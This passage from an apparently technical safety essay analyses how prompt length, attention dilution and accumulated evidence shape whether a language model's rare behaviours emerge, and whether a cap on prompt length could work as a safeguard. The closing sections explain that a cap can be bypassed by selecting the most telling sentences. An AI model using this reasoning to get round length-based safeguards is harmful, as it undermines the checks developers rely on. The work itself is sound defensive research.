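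According to that paper's title, the main difficulty is finding the evidence. A prompt made entirely of the keeper's diary would then suffer little, because there is nothing to search for. But the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) indicates that length does harm even when the model finds everything it needs. If that is right, a long diary could weaken its own effect.

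The text around the evidence also matters. In tests with NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer and added other passages around it. Passages found by a search for text relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew as more were added. By analogy, an essay about lighthouses by the columnist might interfere with the keeper's diary more than a recipe would. On LOFT, another long-context benchmark, models did better with a selection of passages than with the full text.

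This last result conflicts with the simple Bayesian picture, in which more pages from the diary's keeper help on average. But LOFT's extra passages are mostly irrelevant, whereas every page of the diary gives some evidence about who wrote it. A writer can test in an afternoon whether ten well-chosen pages work better than all hundred.

Retrieval matters most when a few sentences carry nearly all the evidence. Suppose the keeper mentions a shipwreck in one sentence out of 1,000 and the columnist in one out of a million, and they otherwise write alike. Each mention carries 6.9 nats of evidence, but the average across all the keeper's sentences is about 0.006. The keeper's text then typically reaches the crossover for a prior of 30 nats after about 5,100 sentences, or 100,000 tokens, and almost all the evidence comes from about five of those sentences (own calculation). If the model misses half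 of those five, the text must be about twice as long.

As a rough guide, one could assume that the evidence per sentence falls with length in the same proportion as NoLiMa accuracy. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy falls to 47% of its starting value for Qwen2.5-7B and to 13% for Qwen3-4B, so the necessary prompt would become two to eight times as long (own calculation). That is a serious problem for a prompt that already fills half the window, but unimportant for one of 140 tokens.

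A direct test would keep the evidence the same and change only the length. One could spread 16 examples of a harmless persona through 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of neutral text and measure the log-odds of the persona at each length. If the log-odds stay the same, the model adds up evidence over that distance. A second series with more examples and no filler would show whether the discount exponent measured on short prompts still holds for long ones.

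### How attention divides its weight

The mechanism by which a transformer reads its prompt sets some limits of its own. Each layer contains several attention heads. For the token being processed, a head computes a score for every token it can see, and turns the scores s into weights with a formula called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all n visible tokens. The weights add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the tokens' information, weighted in this way.

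If no two scores differ by more than D, a token's weight is greatest when it scores D higher than all the others. Its weight is then

e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

For D = 10 and a million tokens, that is 2.2% (own calculation). As the text grows, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/n.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution is unavoidable in transformers with a finite vocabulary. A finite vocabulary keeps the scores within fixed limits in every layer, so every weight in a head that can see the whole text must approach zero as the text grows. They also trained a small one-head model to pick out the largest item from sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they kept doubling the number of items.

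The value of D determines how soon this matters. Veličković and colleagues measured D in two of Google's open models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over all heads was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, but the highest values were 14.8 and 32.7.

| Largest difference in scores, D | Limit at 4,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 (average head, Gemma 7B) | 7.6% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
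| 10 | 85% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 14.8 (highest, Gemma 2B) | 99.8% | 95% | 73% |
| 32.7 (highest, Gemma 7B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*(Own calculation.)*

An average attention head can't concentrate on a single token in a long text, but the most selective heads could still do so at a million tokens. Gemma 7B's most selective head could give one token at least half its attention even in a text of 10^14 tokens (own calculation). These are upper limits. In a long text, many irrelevant tokens may score nearly as high as the relevant one, which then gets much less attention than the limit allows.

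*SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which large gaps between attention scores make a head put nearly all its weight on one token, whether or not that token is relevant. Such a head could not combine evidence from across a diary, because nearly all of its output would come from a single token.

### Many agreeing sentences and one decisive sentence

The limit applies to each token separately, so sentences that favour the same behaviour can together exceed it. If a text of a million tokens contains one 20-token sentence by the keeper, and a head scores each of those tokens 5.8 higher than the other tokens, the sentence gets 0.7% of the weight. If the text contains 1,000 such sentences, they make up 2% of it but get 87% of the weight (own calculation). In a prompt that consists entirely of the keeper's diary, every token the head can attend to is his, whatever the length.

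An attention head computes an average, but Bayes' rule needs a sum. The average over ten of the keeper's sentences looks much like the average over 1,000, although the 1,000 sentences provide a hundred times as much evidence. The network therefore has to recover the number of sentences in some other way. For example, a head could give a high score to the first token of the text, whose weight would then shrink as the text grew. If that token scores 5.8 higher than the rest, its weight falls from 62% after ten sentences to 1.6% after 1,000 and 0.2% after 10,000 (own calculation). The network might hardly distinguish the last two values because they are so close. An imperfect count would make evidence grow more slowly than the text, as in the discounted formula, but this explanation is only a conjecture.

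A single decisive sentence is less certain to change a model's predictions. After 49,999 sentences of diary, there might be one in which an actor is revealed to have been reading aloud and has now closed the book. An ideal predictor would immediately stop predicting text in the keeper's voice. A transformer can do this only if that sentence has enough influence on its next predictions.

Hahn (2019) proves in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing a single token other than the last alters the network's final internal state by at most a constant divided by n. Hahn's clearest example is deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit reverses the answer, but in a long enough string the change barely affects the network's state, so its predictions are no better than chance.

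The constant is so large that the limit hardly matters in practice. For a network with two layers, one head per layer and scores between −5 and 5, Hahn's bound becomes smaller than the original change only beyond about 4 × 10^18 tokens (own calculation). Hahn also points out that, for any fixed maximum length, a transformer with enough heads and layers, or large enough weights, can solve these problems perfectly. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model with a million-token window will overlook the actor. NoLiMa is better evidence for that kind of failure, though it tests retrieval of facts rather than changes of voice.

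The same asymmetry affects the system prompt. One sentence from the developer at the start of the text can be decisive under the instruction hierarchy, but the model has to divide its attention between that sentence and everything that follows. A long prompt could therefore weaken an instruction by diluting attention to it, as well as through the evidence the prompt adds. Measuring the log-odds after neutral text of various lengths would separate the two effects.

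### What a prefix can and cannot change

Within one layer, softmax also prevents a prompt from changing the ratio between the weights a head gives to words in the later text. Without a prompt, a head might give 30% of its weight to one word and 10% to another. If a prompt placed before the text takes half the total weight, the two words get 15% and 5%. Their ratio stays at three to one because the prompt adds the same terms to the denominator of both weights (own calculation). The head's output is then a blend of its output without the prompt and an average over the prompt.

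This holds strictly only in the first layer, and only if the extra text doesn't alter the scores by shifting the words' positions. In later layers, the prompt has already changed the information used to compute the scores, so the ratios can change too. Still, the restriction fits the idea that a prompt selects among behaviours the network already has.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a related limit for a single attention layer. Someone who controls only some of the tokens cannot produce certain outputs, and one can use the layer's weight matrices to calculate a necessary condition for reaching a given output. The theorem doesn't cover a whole network, so it gives no minimum prompt length for a language model.

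Their very short prompts preceded passages of at most 32 tokens. With D = 5.8, ten chosen tokens can take up to 99% of a head's attention weight when competing with 32 others, but only 3% when competing with 100,000 (own calculation). A four-token prompt that works on a short passage may therefore have no noticeable effect in a long conversation.

Some models save computation with sliding-window attention, in which certain layers attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens. Within such a layer, dilution stops increasing once the text fills the sliding window. Older text then affects the output only through layers with a longer range, or by passing from token to token through several layers. A sliding window of 4,096 tokens holds about 205 sentences, so if neither route worked, a prior of 30 nats would require at least 0.15 nats per sentence (own calculation). A developer's figure for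 the context window doesn't show how many layers can attend to all of it.

### Could a cap on prompt length serve as a safeguard?

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory". Whether a cap on length prevents the behaviour depends on α, β and η, and on who chooses the text.

No realistic cap on prompt length protects against every possible prompt. The surprisal limit is the relevant bound for such protection. If the model never gives a token a probability below one in a million, a cap of 100 tokens keeps a behaviour's component below half the weight only when the component's prior is below about one in 10^600. Even if every token had a probability of one in twenty, as in fairly ordinary text, the prior would have to be below about one in 10^130 (own calculation).

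A more modest aim is to keep typical text from the component, such as ordinary pages of the diary, from bringing out the behaviour. A cap of N sentences does this if log(1/α) exceeds the total evidence those sentences can carry, β·N^(1−η). The table gives the prior below which the behaviour stays under half the weight, assuming the first sentence carries 1 nat.

| Cap in tokens | Sentences | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 |
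|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1 in 10^217 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 10^2,171 | 1 in 10^31 | 1 in 240 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 10^21,715 | 1 in 10^97 | 1 in 6,000 |

*(Own calculation. For other values of β, multiply the exponent of ten by β.)*

Without discounting, even a 1,000-token cap limits only extremely rare behaviours. At η = 0.8, an ordinary million-token window already limits any behaviour rarer than one in 6,000. Lowering the cap to 10,000 tokens would reduce the odds a prompt can reach by a further factor of about 190 (own calculation).

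Half the weight is too lenient a threshold for a safeguard, because a behaviour could stay below it and still appear in 49% of answers. To stay below one in 1,000, the behaviour must be another 6.9 nats rarer. With a prior of 30 nats, β = 5 and no discounting, the cap would fall from 120 tokens to about 90 (own calculation).

The available measurements give little support for capping prompt length. With the values for Llama 2 chat, a prior of 30 nats and β between 5 and 20, the crossover comes after 30 to 120 tokens (own calculation). A cap that short would reject many single-paragraph prompts. The persona experiments show discounting, but the crossovers came within 128 examples, and much sooner in a larger model, so a cap that worked for one model might fail for its successor.

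A cap on prompt length is less effective against someone who selects the text. In the shipwreck example, typical pages need about 100,000 tokens to bring out the behaviour, so a cap of 10,000 would stop them by a wide margin. It would not stop someone who copies out only the sentences about shipwrecks, because five of them are enough, or 100 tokens (own calculation). A cap therefore has to be based on the sentences that provide the most evidence, since the average evidence per sentence determines only how long a typical text must be.

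A cap on prompt length is most plausible as a safeguard when the evidence for a rare behaviour is spread so thinly and evenly that no selection of sentences is much more informative than the rest, or when the model heavily discounts long prompts. For example, if the behaviour has a prior of 30 nats and no sentence adds more than 0.01 nats, a cap of 10,000 tokens allows at most 5 nats and keeps the behaviour's weight below one in 70 billion (own calculation). However, by Pinsker's inequality, two components this similar differ by at most 0.14 in average score, so such a cap mostly prevents small shifts in behaviour.

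To test a cap without knowing α, β or η, a developer can fill the permitted length with the most telling harmless text available, measure the log-odds of the behaviour, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.
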